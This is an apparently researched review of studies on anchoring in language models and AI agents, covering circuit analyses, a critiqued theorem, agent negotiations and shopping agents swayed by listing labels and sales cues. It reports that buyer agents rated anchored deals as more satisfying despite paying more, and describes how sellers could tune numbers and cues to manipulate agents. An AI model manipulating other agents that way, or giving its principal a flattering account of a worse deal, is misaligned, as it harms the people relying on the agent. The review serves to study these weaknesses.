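Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman looked for the connections between model components that carry the anchor's influence. They made 100 estimation questions multiple-choice, with nine options that always included the correct answer and both anchors. For one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine introduces the anchor. The control prompt is identical except that a string of X's of the same length replaces the number.

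They measured the competition between the correct answer and the anchor with logits, the scores a model gives to options before converting them to probabilities:

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

A lower m means that the correct answer has become less likely relative to the anchor. Anchors lowered m on average in all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. High anchors lowered m by 1.41 in the tuned Llama model, which divides the odds of the correct option over the anchor option by about 4. In the tuned Qwen model, they lowered m by 7.10, which divides those odds by about 1,200.

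The average estimates moved less, by 2 per cent of the range of options for the tuned Llama model and 20 per cent for the tuned Qwen model. A correct option with a large lead can lose much of it and still rank first. Part of the effect may also be simple repetition, because the number from the slot machine appears again in the list of options, and a buyer who names a price has no such list.

The next step treats the model as a network. Its components are the nodes, and the connections through which information flows between them are the edges. A fast approximation scores each edge by how much the anchor changes it and how strongly that change affects m. The researchers keep the highest-scoring edges as they were in the control run and take everything else from the run with the anchor. They then calculate how much of the original difference the kept edges restore, which they call faithfulness:

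faithfulness = (m with the kept edges − m with the anchor) ÷ (m in the control run − m with the anchor)

If m is 3 in the control run, 1 with the anchor and 2.8 with the kept edges, faithfulness is 1.8/2, or 0.9.

Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best method for selecting edges, the connections between components, scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while methods that selected whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. An anchor therefore seems to influence the model through particular connections, and there is probably no single faulty component that a developer could switch off.

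High and low anchors mostly used the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5 per cent of connections for one kind of anchor were also in the top 5 per cent for the other, and each set worked almost as well for the other kind. The sets transferred less well between the base and tuned versions of a model. With low anchors, the base Qwen model's own top 5 per cent had a faithfulness of 0.92, but the set found in the tuned version scored only 0.29 when the researchers used it in the base model. A developer who weakened these connections would have to check them again after further training.

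The location of the important edges also varied between model families. They lay early in the network in the Llama models, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models. Huang and colleagues had patched only a Llama model, so their description of anchoring as shallow may not apply to other families.

These pathways explain changes in m, which is only a partial measure of anchoring. For high anchors in the tuned Llama model, the change in m correlated at just 0.18 with the shift in the estimate. Owusu and colleagues also tested only irrelevant numbers, not informative ones, so we don't know whether the same connections carry useful evidence. Blocking them might keep a shopping agent from being misled by a number from a slot machine, but it might also keep the agent from using a genuine price.

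### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that no amount of training could remove anchoring completely from today's language models. They make three assumptions:

- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives some attention to an earlier one.
- Tokens can attend only to what came before them, a restriction called causal masking.
- The output depends on both the content of the text and its order.

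Their theorem on anchoring uses the first two. It concerns an anchor, a, that comes before a question, q, and it is about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem states that the estimate, ŷ, always retains some information about the anchor:

I(ŷ; a | q) ≥ I_min > 0

Wu, Guo and Yiu start their proof by splitting the activation at the question into two parts. One part comes from the question itself, and the other is the sum over all layers of the attention weight on the anchor times the information stored there. Softmax, the standard formula for attention, gives every earlier token some weight, so this sum includes something from the anchor. They then use a linear approximation to conclude that some of the anchor's information must reach the output.

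That last step doesn't follow from the assumptions. A model could attend to the anchor in every layer and then multiply the anchor's contribution by zero just before producing its answer. It would satisfy the assumptions, but its answer wouldn't depend on the anchor. A linear approximation can suggest how information usually flows without establishing a minimum that holds for every model.

The bound is also impossibly high for the standard experiment with two equally likely anchors. For a model with 32 layers, average attention of 0.05 to the anchor and 2 nats of information in each layer, the paper multiplies the three figures to get a minimum of 3.2 nats, which it calls an order-of-magnitude estimate. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) The two-anchor experiment involves only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about which anchor the model saw, and the answer can't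 contain more than that.

Even a correct version of the theorem would show less than the word "anchoring" suggests. Mutual information doesn't distinguish a model that moves toward the anchor from one that moves away, and it doesn't show whether the influence is large enough to matter. Any system that can learn from a list price must let some numbers affect its answers, so the practical goal is to keep the effect of irrelevant ones small. Jhang's index of 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b suggests that a model can come close to that goal.

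The paper's experiments support a more modest claim. Wu, Guo and Yiu put an anchor in each of eight positions in a short text and tested 12 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The anchor had less effect the later it appeared, which fits the idea that early information has an advantage. Overall anchoring rates for the six models they list ranged from 38 to 51 per cent.

They also tested 289 people and found stronger anchoring when the anchor came before the background information than after it. Their theory predicted a difference of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and they report 0.52. But the means and standard deviations they give imply a difference of about 0.79, so the experiment supports the predicted direction but not the predicted size.

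### Why published results conflict

The same model can look susceptible in one study and resistant in another. GPT-4o had an average index of 0.34 on the comparison questions in SynAnchors. In a pricing scenario in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, its index was 0.13 and GPT-4.5's was 0.06, while the other models gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor.

Findings also differ on whether stronger models are better at resisting irrelevant numbers. Huang and colleagues found that they are, whereas Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that hints consistently swayed stronger GPT models. But some of Lou and Sun's hints were facts or expert opinions, which can deserve some weight. A model that understood them better might follow them more, so these results don't necessarily conflict with slot machines having less effect on stronger models.

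Some disagreements arise because researchers summarize the same behavior differently. A model with an index of 0.39 on every question would average within the typical human range. Under the SynAnchors rule, which requires an index above 0.4, it would count as anchored on none of them.

Vaccaro examined how much such choices matter by running many versions of one experiment. She combined nine models from three families with three system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives. She also varied the distance of the anchor, the way the prompt introduced it, the question, and whether the analysis excluded outliers:

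9 models × 3 system prompts × 3 distances × 3 introductions × 5 questions × 2 outlier rules = 2,430 versions

Each version was a defensible experiment that a researcher might have published alone, yet the indices ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different families, reported human-like anchoring in all three, and cited their agreement as evidence of a robust result. A different selection from the same data would have supported the opposite conclusion.

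Vaccaro leaves open whether anchoring in language models is real. The range of results shows how far a selective report could mislead, but not which choices caused the variation or how much of it was chance. The 2,430 versions also aren't independent, since the two outlier rules are applied to the same answers.

Her remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Jhang preregistered in October 2026, so the tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b are harder to dismiss as a lucky selection. That objection is stronger for the striking index for Qwen3-8B, because Jhang included that model only as a descriptive benchmark and planned no hypothesis tests for it.

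### From estimates to actions

Irrelevant numbers can have a large effect on an agent's decisions even when its anchoring index is small. Suppose a buying agent values a camera at $400 and the seller will accept $405. With an index of 0.04, raising an irrelevant number by $250 would raise the agent's estimate by $10, and the agent would buy a camera it should have declined. If the seller wanted $450, the same shift wouldn't change the decision. Estimation tests measure the size of the shift but not how often it changes a decision.

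The questions in these tests also have correct answers that a model may know. Even a well-informed agent can't be sure what a used camera or a consulting contract is worth, and Owusu and Feldman found models most susceptible under uncertainty. A strong model's low index on geography questions may therefore understate how far a seller could move it.

Most estimation tests record only one answer, so they miss how a model responds to further pressure, which an agent may face over several rounds. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" once often led Claude to replace its own recommendation with a price suggested earlier, even an implausible one. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously.

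Experimenters usually fix their anchors in advance and average the results over many questions. A seller could instead try many numbers and ways of presenting them, and keep the combination that worked best on the buyer's model. The average index is a poor guide to that case, and the extremes in Vaccaro's data may be a better one.

The internal evidence comes from conditions even less like those of agents in use. The patching and circuit studies examined models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) and asked them for short answers. An agent built on a current model may reason at length, look up other prices and make a counteroffer before it commits to anything. Each step could weaken an irrelevant number's effect or repeat the number, and a test that ends with an estimate can't show which happens.

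## Does the opening offer decide what negotiating agents agree on?

In a negotiation, an agent that receives a high opening offer can make a low counteroffer, ask for reasons or walk away. Takenami and colleagues tested whether a high opening still raises the final price. They took 161 items from a collection of Craigslist bargaining dialogues, gave a seller agent and a buyer agent a target price each, and had them negotiate over every item twice, with different personality traits each time. That made 322 negotiations in each of three conditions:

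- In the baseline, neither agent received advice about opening offers.
- In the anchoring condition, the seller's instructions explained the anchoring effect and told it to open above its target price.
- In the warned condition, the seller had the same instructions, and the buyer's instructions described the tactic and suggested three responses: keep to its own target, make a low counteroffer, and ask the seller to justify the price.

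To score the deals, the researchers derived price limits from the two targets. For one apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, a gap of $1,020. They divided the gap in the ratio 3:4:3, into steps of $306, $408 and $306. This put the seller's minimum at $1,836 and the buyer's maximum at $2,244. The buyer's score is then:

buyer's utility = (buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

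A buyer that pays its target scores 1, one that pays its calculated maximum scores 0, and one that pays more than that has a negative score. These are the average scores:

| Buyer's model | Baseline | Seller anchors | Seller anchors, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |
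| o1 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

In the first four rows, both agents ran on the same model. The o1 buyers faced GPT-4o sellers, and the QwQ buyers faced Qwen2.5 sellers.

Every buyer did worse when the seller anchored. GPT-4o's scores imply that the average price rose from about 73 to about 99 per cent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, which gave sellers almost their full target price. A warning helped the GPT-4o buyers recover only about a sixth of that loss.

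OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ are models trained to reason at length before they answer. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes buyers less prone to anchoring, but the results for o1 only partly support this. Its score fell by 0.40 without a warning, about as much as GPT-4o's, and by 0.20 with one, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o. When there was no warning, QwQ's score fell less than that of Qwen2.5, the model it was built on. When there was a warning, QwQ's score did not fall.

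A few dollars on cheap items can shift averages that also cover much larger deals. For a stool with targets of $13 and $15, paying one extra dollar lowers the buyer's utility by 0.71. For the apartment, the same drop takes about $510.

### A changed seller as well as a changed price

The apartment negotiations show how the final price rose. Both agents ran on GPT-4o and had the same personality traits in each version:

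| Step | Baseline | Seller told to anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's opening offer | $2,550 | $2,750 |
| Buyer's first counteroffer | $1,530 | $1,530 |
| Seller's second offer | $2,300 | $2,650 |
| Buyer's second counteroffer | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Seller's third offer, accepted | $2,150 | $2,450 |
| Buyer's utility | 0.13 | −0.29 |

The utilities come from the formula: (2,244 − 2,150) ÷ 714 is about 0.13, and (2,244 − 2,450) ÷ 714 is about −0.29.

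The buyer made the same counteroffers in both versions, so the higher opening did not visibly change what it was willing to propose. The seller, however, conceded $250 after the first counteroffer in the baseline but only $100 when instructed to anchor. The settlement rose by $300, although the opening rose by only $200. A pull toward the opening price would be unlikely to raise the settlement by more than the opening rose.

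The seller's instructions probably explain some of this. The seller was told to use anchoring "to gain an advantage in the negotiation", which could make it bargain harder in every round. In the anchoring version, it also suggested it might include utilities and offer flexible lease terms. The buyer's instructions allowed it to pay more for such perks, a rule the researchers added to keep negotiations from breaking down. The study therefore measures the overall effect of telling a seller to use anchoring, not just the effect of a high opening price.

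A different buyer model can also undo much of the effect. In the warned condition, GPT-4o sellers opened at $2,850 for the same apartment against both a GPT-4o buyer and an o1 buyer. The GPT-4o buyer settled at $2,400 and the o1 buyer at $1,950. In 50 such pairs with identical opening offers, o1 got the lower price 35 times.

### Paying more and reporting a better negotiation

After each negotiation, the agents answered a 16-question survey designed for human negotiators, with ratings from 1 to 7. The GPT-4o buyers' average rating of the outcome was 4.96 in the baseline and 5.00 when the seller anchored. Their rating of the process rose from 5.30 to 5.42. In 32 of the 50 cases that the researchers read closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the anchored negotiation, despite the higher price. Some of the GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 buyers' ratings fell slightly.

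Takenami and colleagues suggest that buyers treated the seller's concessions as a success. In the anchored apartment deal, the price came down by $300, so the agent could truthfully tell its principal that it had negotiated a $300 reduction. The surveys suggest that principals can't rely on an agent's own account to learn whether a high opening offer cost them money. They aren't evidence that the agents felt anything, and the average ratings changed when the researchers gave the finished dialogues back to the models and asked again.

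A formal score can contain the same mistake. Oh and colleagues score buyers partly on negotiation power, which is the reduction from the opening price divided by the difference between the opening price and the seller's cost. Suppose the camera in their experiment cost the seller $350. The buyer that paid $444.60 after an opening of $550 would score 0.53, while the buyer that paid $432.10 after an opening of $520 would score slightly lower, at 0.52, despite getting a better deal. The share of the surplus doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on the opening price.

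### First and final prices move together

Other studies compare many negotiations to see whether those that start high also end high. An early example, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), introduced a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena. In the price game, a seller knows what an object cost to produce, a buyer knows the most it would pay, and the seller makes the first offer. Across 100 games between GPT-4 agents, the first and final prices had a Spearman correlation of 0.716. This statistic compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that the games ranked in the same order by first price and by final price.

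GPT-4 also tended to propose a price near the average of the two latest offers. This habit alone would make a high opening offer raise the final price. It could even lead the buyer to act against its own interest. When the buyer valued the object at about ten times its cost, 41 per cent of the buyer's counteroffers were higher than the seller's latest asking price.

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) repeated the price game with newer models, each playing against itself. Over 100 games per model, the correlation between the opening offer and the agreed price was about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that better reasoning has not removed anchoring.

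Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers' openings fell on a small number of round prices. Production costs varied between 20 and 40 units of the game's currency, but many openings were exactly 50, and most of the others were multiples of five. Openings calculated from costs would have been spread more smoothly. The researchers call this semantic anchoring, although no outside number was involved. It looks more like a preference for familiar prices, which an opponent could learn to predict.

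### How a correlation can arise without anchoring

The seller's cost can influence both the opening offer and the final price, so a high correlation between them does not show that the opening caused the final price. A seller with a cost of 38 will tend to open higher than one with a cost of 22, and it can't profitably settle below 38. Opening and final prices would rise together even if the buyer ignored the opening. This could plausibly explain part of the 2024 result.

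The buyer can also learn about the seller's cost from the opening offer. *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining* (de Haan and Linde, 2022) uses a bargaining game with human players. In that game, a seller that wants to maximize its expected profit should ask for 550 points plus half its cost, so a seller with a cost of 200 asks for 650 and one with a cost of 600 asks for 850. A buyer that knows this rule can work out the cost from the price. In a longer negotiation, a buyer that raised its bid after inferring a high cost would be responding sensibly, but its behavior would look just like anchoring.

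Ríos and colleagues tried to make games with different costs and values comparable by converting each price to its position in the zone of possible agreement:

normalized price = (price − seller's cost) ÷ (buyer's value − seller's cost)

A normalized price of 0 equals the seller's cost, and a normalized price of 1 equals the most the buyer would pay. The formula uses the same cost and the same value for the opening and the final price, and this can create a correlation by itself. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 45:

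| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Normalized opening | Normalized final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The actual prices never change, so they can't be evidence that one influences the other. But the normalized prices rise and fall together, and their correlation would be above 0.9 over the full range of costs and values in the experiment. The example is close to what the sellers did, since many of them opened at 50.

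Normalization doesn't always have this effect. If the agents had always settled at the midpoint of the zone, every normalized final price would have been 0.5, and there would have been no correlation. The reported figures therefore rule out an even split every time, but they don't show how much the opening offer mattered.

Repeating the games at other temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, where the correlations were 0.71 for Claude and 0.90 for Gemini, a seller's cost explains almost all the variation in its opening. A better test would compare many games with the same seller's cost and buyer's value but different openings.

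### When the opening offer reveals what the buyer knows

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the clearest example of a strong correlation that comes mostly from information. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine main models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The two have up to ten rounds to negotiate an order quantity and a total payment.

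The buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 on average). The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. An extra unit earns the pair $30 if a customer buys it and loses them $30 if nobody does, so their joint profit is highest when the order equals average demand.

In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The opening and final quantities correlated at 0.911 when the buyer opened, but at only 0.164 when the seller did. Buyers' numbers might therefore seem to be much stronger anchors than sellers'.

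But buyers opened at 77.8 units on average when demand was high and at 41.6 when it was low. Those quantities were already close to the best ones, so the final contracts stayed near them. Sellers didn't know the demand and opened at 60.5 on average, after which the quantity moved up or down depending on the buyer. Separating the two kinds of buyer removes most of the contrast:

| Correlation between opening and final terms | Buyer opens | Seller opens |
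|---|---|---|
| Quantity, all negotiations | 0.911 | 0.164 |
| Quantity, high demand | 0.349 | 0.435 |
| Quantity, low demand | 0.310 | 0.269 |
| Payment, high demand | 0.687 | 0.725 |
| Payment, low demand | 0.628 | 0.478 |

When demand was high, the seller's opening quantity was the better predictor of the final quantity. The correlation of 0.911 arose mainly because buyers with different demand ordered different amounts. Researchers who recorded the offers but not the buyers' private information could easily mistake this correlation for very strong anchoring.

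The correlations that remain within each demand level could reflect real anchoring, especially for payments, which determine how the two sides divide the profit. But they don't prove it, because they combine nine models with different bargaining styles and several settings for how costly delay was to each side. A model that opens with low payments as a buyer and gives in easily as a seller would produce a correlation when it plays against itself, even if the seller wasn't anchored.

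### Changing only the first price

The camera experiment by Oh and colleagues is closer to a causal test, because they set the seller's first price themselves. They also ran a version in which the buyer made the first offer. The table gives the average price paid by buyers running on three older Google models:

| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
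| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

All three models paid more after the higher opening, with an anchoring index of 0.49 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, 0.42 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.18 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The seller's cost can't explain these price differences, though it could explain the results of the studies that only compared first and final prices.

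Even so, the experiment doesn't show which agent the number influenced. The seller's opening offer stays in its context, and the seller may base its concessions on it. A seller that always comes down by a fifth would finish at $440 after opening at $550 and at $416 after opening at $520, even against a buyer that ignored the first price. To isolate the buyer's response, an experimenter would have to script the seller's later offers as well.

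Averages over completed deals also leave out failed negotiations. In the benchmark's basic market, Gemini 1.5 Pro closed 72 per cent of its negotiations and Gemini 1.5 Flash closed 62 per cent. If a higher opening offer drives away some buyers, a seller could get a better average price and still earn less overall.

Some buyers' offers were so erratic that any single effect was hard to trace. Oh and colleagues describe one negotiation in which a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered $480, then $475, then $450, and finally $480 again. People rarely withdraw a concession and then make it again.

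### Is it better to open?

Two of the three Gemini models got lower prices as buyers when they made the opening offer, as expected if opening offers are strong anchors. The third, Gemini 1.5 Flash, paid its highest price when it opened, so the advantage of going first depended on how the buyer used it.

Liang and Xu found that opening gave buyers almost no advantage. Buyers received 54.1 per cent of the surplus when they opened and 52.8 per cent when they didn't. This comparison is easier to interpret than the correlations because the experimenters decided who would open. The cost of delay to each side mattered much more. Buyers got 70.9 per cent when delay cost the seller more and 40.2 per cent when it cost the buyer much more.

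These findings don't rule out that the size of the opening offer matters. A high first price may help a seller while a low one hurts it, so that opening brings little advantage on average. An opening offer also limits how much the agent making it can gain. Suppose a camera costs the seller $40 and the buyer would pay up to $130. A seller that opens at $80 has given the buyer at least $50 of the $90 surplus before the buyer responds, because the price is very unlikely to rise above the seller's own offer. The seller might have done better by letting the buyer open.

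### First offers between people

De Haan and Linde review decades of research on first offers between people. Many experiments found that higher opening offers lead to higher counteroffers, and a 2005 meta-analysis by Orr and Guthrie found that the effect was only a little weaker among experienced or well-informed negotiators. But most of this research used hypothetical bargaining or no financial incentives. It also has the same problem as the agent studies, because an opening offer can reveal the other side's position. In one experiment, making the first offer put experienced bargainers at a disadvantage. In another, negotiators lost the benefit of making the first offer when they also disclosed which issue mattered most to them.

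De Haan and Linde designed their own experiment to separate anchoring from information. A producer with a private cost proposed a price to a retailer, who could only accept or reject it. Before naming the price, most producers had to say whether it would be higher or lower than a certain number. The groups differed only in where that number came from:

- a random draw between 0 and 1,100
- a partner of the retailer who shared the retailer's profit but did not know the resale price
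- the same kind of partner, who did know the resale price
- the retailer who would accept or reject the offer, and who knew the resale price

A fifth group named a price without seeing a number. Comparing the random draw with the uninformed partner shows whether people resist a number chosen by someone with opposing interests. Comparing the uninformed partner with the other two sources shows whether people treat the number as information.

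Each point in the random number raised the producer's price by about 0.22 points. Numbers from interested parties had at least as large an effect, and none of the differences between the groups were significant. Producers apparently didn't become more guarded when they knew an opponent had chosen the number. But with only about 30 producers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

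The people who chose the numbers did not benefit significantly from them. Retailers wanted low prices, but the average price was no lower when they or their partners could choose the number. De Haan and Linde suggest that the retailers didn't realize how useful a low number would be. So a number can influence an opponent without getting its sender a better deal.

This design would also work for agents. An experimenter could tell one copy of a buyer agent that a random number generator produced the seller's opening offer, and tell another copy that the seller chose it. If the offer had a larger effect when the seller chose it, that would suggest the agent was drawing an inference.

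### Can an extreme opening backfire?

An extreme demand is risky between people because they sometimes prefer no deal to an unfair one. In de Haan and Linde's experiment, retailers rejected about half of all offers, whereas standard theory predicts 30 per cent. Psychologists also describe reactance, in which people who sense pressure push back to protect their freedom of choice. An opening offer that looks manipulative could lose its effect or end the negotiation.

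There is some evidence of similar behavior in older agents. Bianchi and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents negotiate how to split $100 that one of them held. Neither got anything if they failed to agree. The agent without the money was told to be cunning and to insult its opponent. It got the larger share in 82 per cent of the games with an unequal result, but its average payoff of about $49 was no better than without the instructions, because some negotiations failed. When a buyer and a seller negotiated a price instead, the same instructions did increase the buyer's payoff. In both games the agent's manner was aggressive as well as its numbers, so the results don't isolate the effect of the opening offer.

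More recent agents seem to walk away less often. Liang and Xu paired Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max with one another in 1,440 negotiations, and every one ended in agreement. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers as a buyer claimed between 82 and 92 per cent of the surplus. Its opponents bargained it down but never refused to deal, and it finished with 67 per cent on average, the best result of the three.

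Gemini 3 Pro may have done well for other reasons, such as making smaller concessions later. Such differences also affect who gains when people bring unequal agents to a market. The experiment also wasn't a hard test of extreme openings. The agents had no one else to trade with and earned nothing without a deal, so any profitable offer was better than leaving. A buyer that could choose among ten sellers might drop the one with the most extreme price.

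People also adjust their openings to their bargaining position more than agents do. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared human negotiators with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. The models consistently opened at the extremes of the zone of possible agreement, whatever their leverage, and more capable models did not negotiate better. If an agent opens the same way from a weak position as from a strong one, an opponent can infer little from its opening about how far it can move, and should give that opening less weight than the same offer from a person.

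All of these models now have successors. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested newer models but did not vary the first offer on its own, so their results can't show whether the first offer affects newer models less.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

An agent that almost never walks away may accept a deal its principal should have refused. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any offer that would give them a negative profit, then counted the agreements in which at least one side had accepted an expected loss. The negative scores in the study by Takenami and colleagues don't prove that agents accept such deals, because those buyers had only a target, which they were allowed to exceed.

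The weakest of three tiers of models agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of deals, the middle tier in 0.6 per cent and the strongest in 0.0 per cent. Within the weakest tier, these contracts came mostly from the two models without a reasoning mode. GPT-4o-mini agreed to them in 36.2 per cent of its deals and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers, did so in 2.9 per cent. Since the two models without reasoning were also the oldest, the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

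Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers (5.1 per cent against 1.4 per cent). A seller only has to compare the payment with its production cost, but a buyer has to allow for unsold stock. Suppose a buyer with low demand orders 40 units for $2,200. Selling all 40 at $60 would bring in $2,400, so the contract seems to earn $200. But demand varies around 40 with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the buyer can't sell more than it ordered. On average, it will sell about 36 units, take in about $2,160 and lose about $40.

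In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu classified, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. In the other 29, the seller had accepted less than its cost. Even among the strongest models, three of the 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies ended in a loss-making contract, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

The experiment didn't test whether the opening offer caused these losses, and miscalculation alone could explain them. But a buyer that thinks it breaks even at $2,400 has no reason to refuse $2,200, so a seller's high opening offer can lead it to pay more than its real limit without any sign of trouble in the conversation. A separate program that calculated the expected profit before the agent signed would catch the error regardless of the opening offer.

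## How do list prices, discounts and sales claims move shopping agents?

A shopping agent reads several listings and picks one, usually with no chance to haggle, so a seller who wants to steer it has to do so through the listing. Two research groups measured how well this works by randomly changing parts of listings and recording which products the agents chose.

### Choosing between two products

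*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a program that edits web pages before an agent reads them. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs and an instruction to add the best product to the shopping cart. It can click, scroll and switch tabs. A run ends when the agent adds a product or has taken ten actions.

The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and ten short sales cues, such as "This product is a best seller!" and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". They tested every pair and cue three ways, with the cue on the first product, on the second, and on neither, for a total of 1,500 choices. They then repeated the experiment with equal ratings within each pair, and again with equal ratings and prices. The experiment covered 17 models, and 30 people split the original 1,500 choices.

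The effects are in percentage points. An effect of 30 for the cheaper product means that an agent picks it 65 per cent of the time and the dearer one 35 per cent, other things being equal. These are the results for seven of the models and for people:

| Chooser | Higher rated | Cheaper | Sales cue | Cheaper, ratings equal | Sales cue, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 75.5 | 53.3 |
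| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 53.1 | 62.1 |
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 55.5 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 75.1 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 93.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

Most models relied on ratings first. When ratings were equal, price usually determined the choice, and when prices were equal too, a single sentence often did. GPT-4.1 Nano hardly responded to ratings, prices or such sentences because it nearly always bought the product it viewed first. This order effect was 88.8 points, compared with 4 for people.

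Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people, whose choices shifted by 4 to 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick's price effect of 93.2 points can't be compared directly with the human results, because it comes from pairs with equal ratings, which people never saw. On the original pairs, its price effect was 30.2 points and people's was 9.4. An average over 30 people can also hide strong preferences. If some shoppers always take the cheaper product and others distrust cheap products, their choices partly cancel out. Running one model many times is more like asking the same shopper repeatedly.

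The agents responded more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. Once one product was clearly cheaper, cutting its price further had little effect, even when the other product cost twice as much. An agent like this can choose sensibly when the products are otherwise alike, but poorly when it has to decide whether a better product is worth an extra $5 or $50.

A free second item can sway an agent even when it is worth little to the shopper. The offer raised the choice of consumables such as cheese and cookies by 41.9 points on the original pairs, and the choice of durable goods such as mirrors and digital cameras by 37.2 points. Most people who buy a packet of cookies can use a second, but few people who want a camera need two. The instructions didn't include how many items the shopper wanted, so the agents may have valued the second camera at its full price.

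### Choosing from a page of eight

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a simulated shop called ACES. It shows eight products in two rows of four, with all the information on one page. The researchers took the listings from Amazon in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to choose something suitable for a typical person.

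In the simplest test, one listing was cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, so there was one correct choice. When the discount was 1 per cent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper listing in more than 63 per cent of runs, and GPT-4o failed in 25 per cent. Both did much better when the discount was 10 per cent. When the only difference was a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated listing 71.7 per cent of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Missing a 1 per cent discount costs the shopper very little, but it means that something other than price or quality decided the purchase.

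To find out what did, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a notice that only a few remained. They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in which each product has a score, U:

chance of choosing product j = e^U(j) ÷ the sum of e^U over all eight products

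For Claude Sonnet 4, the score falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price and rises by 1.060 if the product has the Overall Pick label. The label therefore offsets a price increase of g when

1.623 × ln(1 + g) = 1.060

which gives g ≈ 0.92. By this formula, a seller with the label could charge 92 per cent more and be chosen as often as before. The same calculation with the other published coefficients gives these price increases:

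| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Pick label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures apply the formula beyond the price changes tested, which the researchers kept small enough to leave the products recognizably the same. Their rough size is still striking for a label the researchers assigned at random. In a real shop, the label would be some evidence of quality, so an agent that gave it weight wouldn't necessarily be wrong. Position on the page is weaker evidence, and the models disagreed about which positions were good. All three favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. These preferences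 remained when the agents read a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot.

For a product that would otherwise be chosen 10 per cent of the time, a "Sponsored" label cut the rate to 8.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0 per cent with GPT-4.1. The scarcity notice had no clear effect on either model and made Gemini less likely to choose the product.

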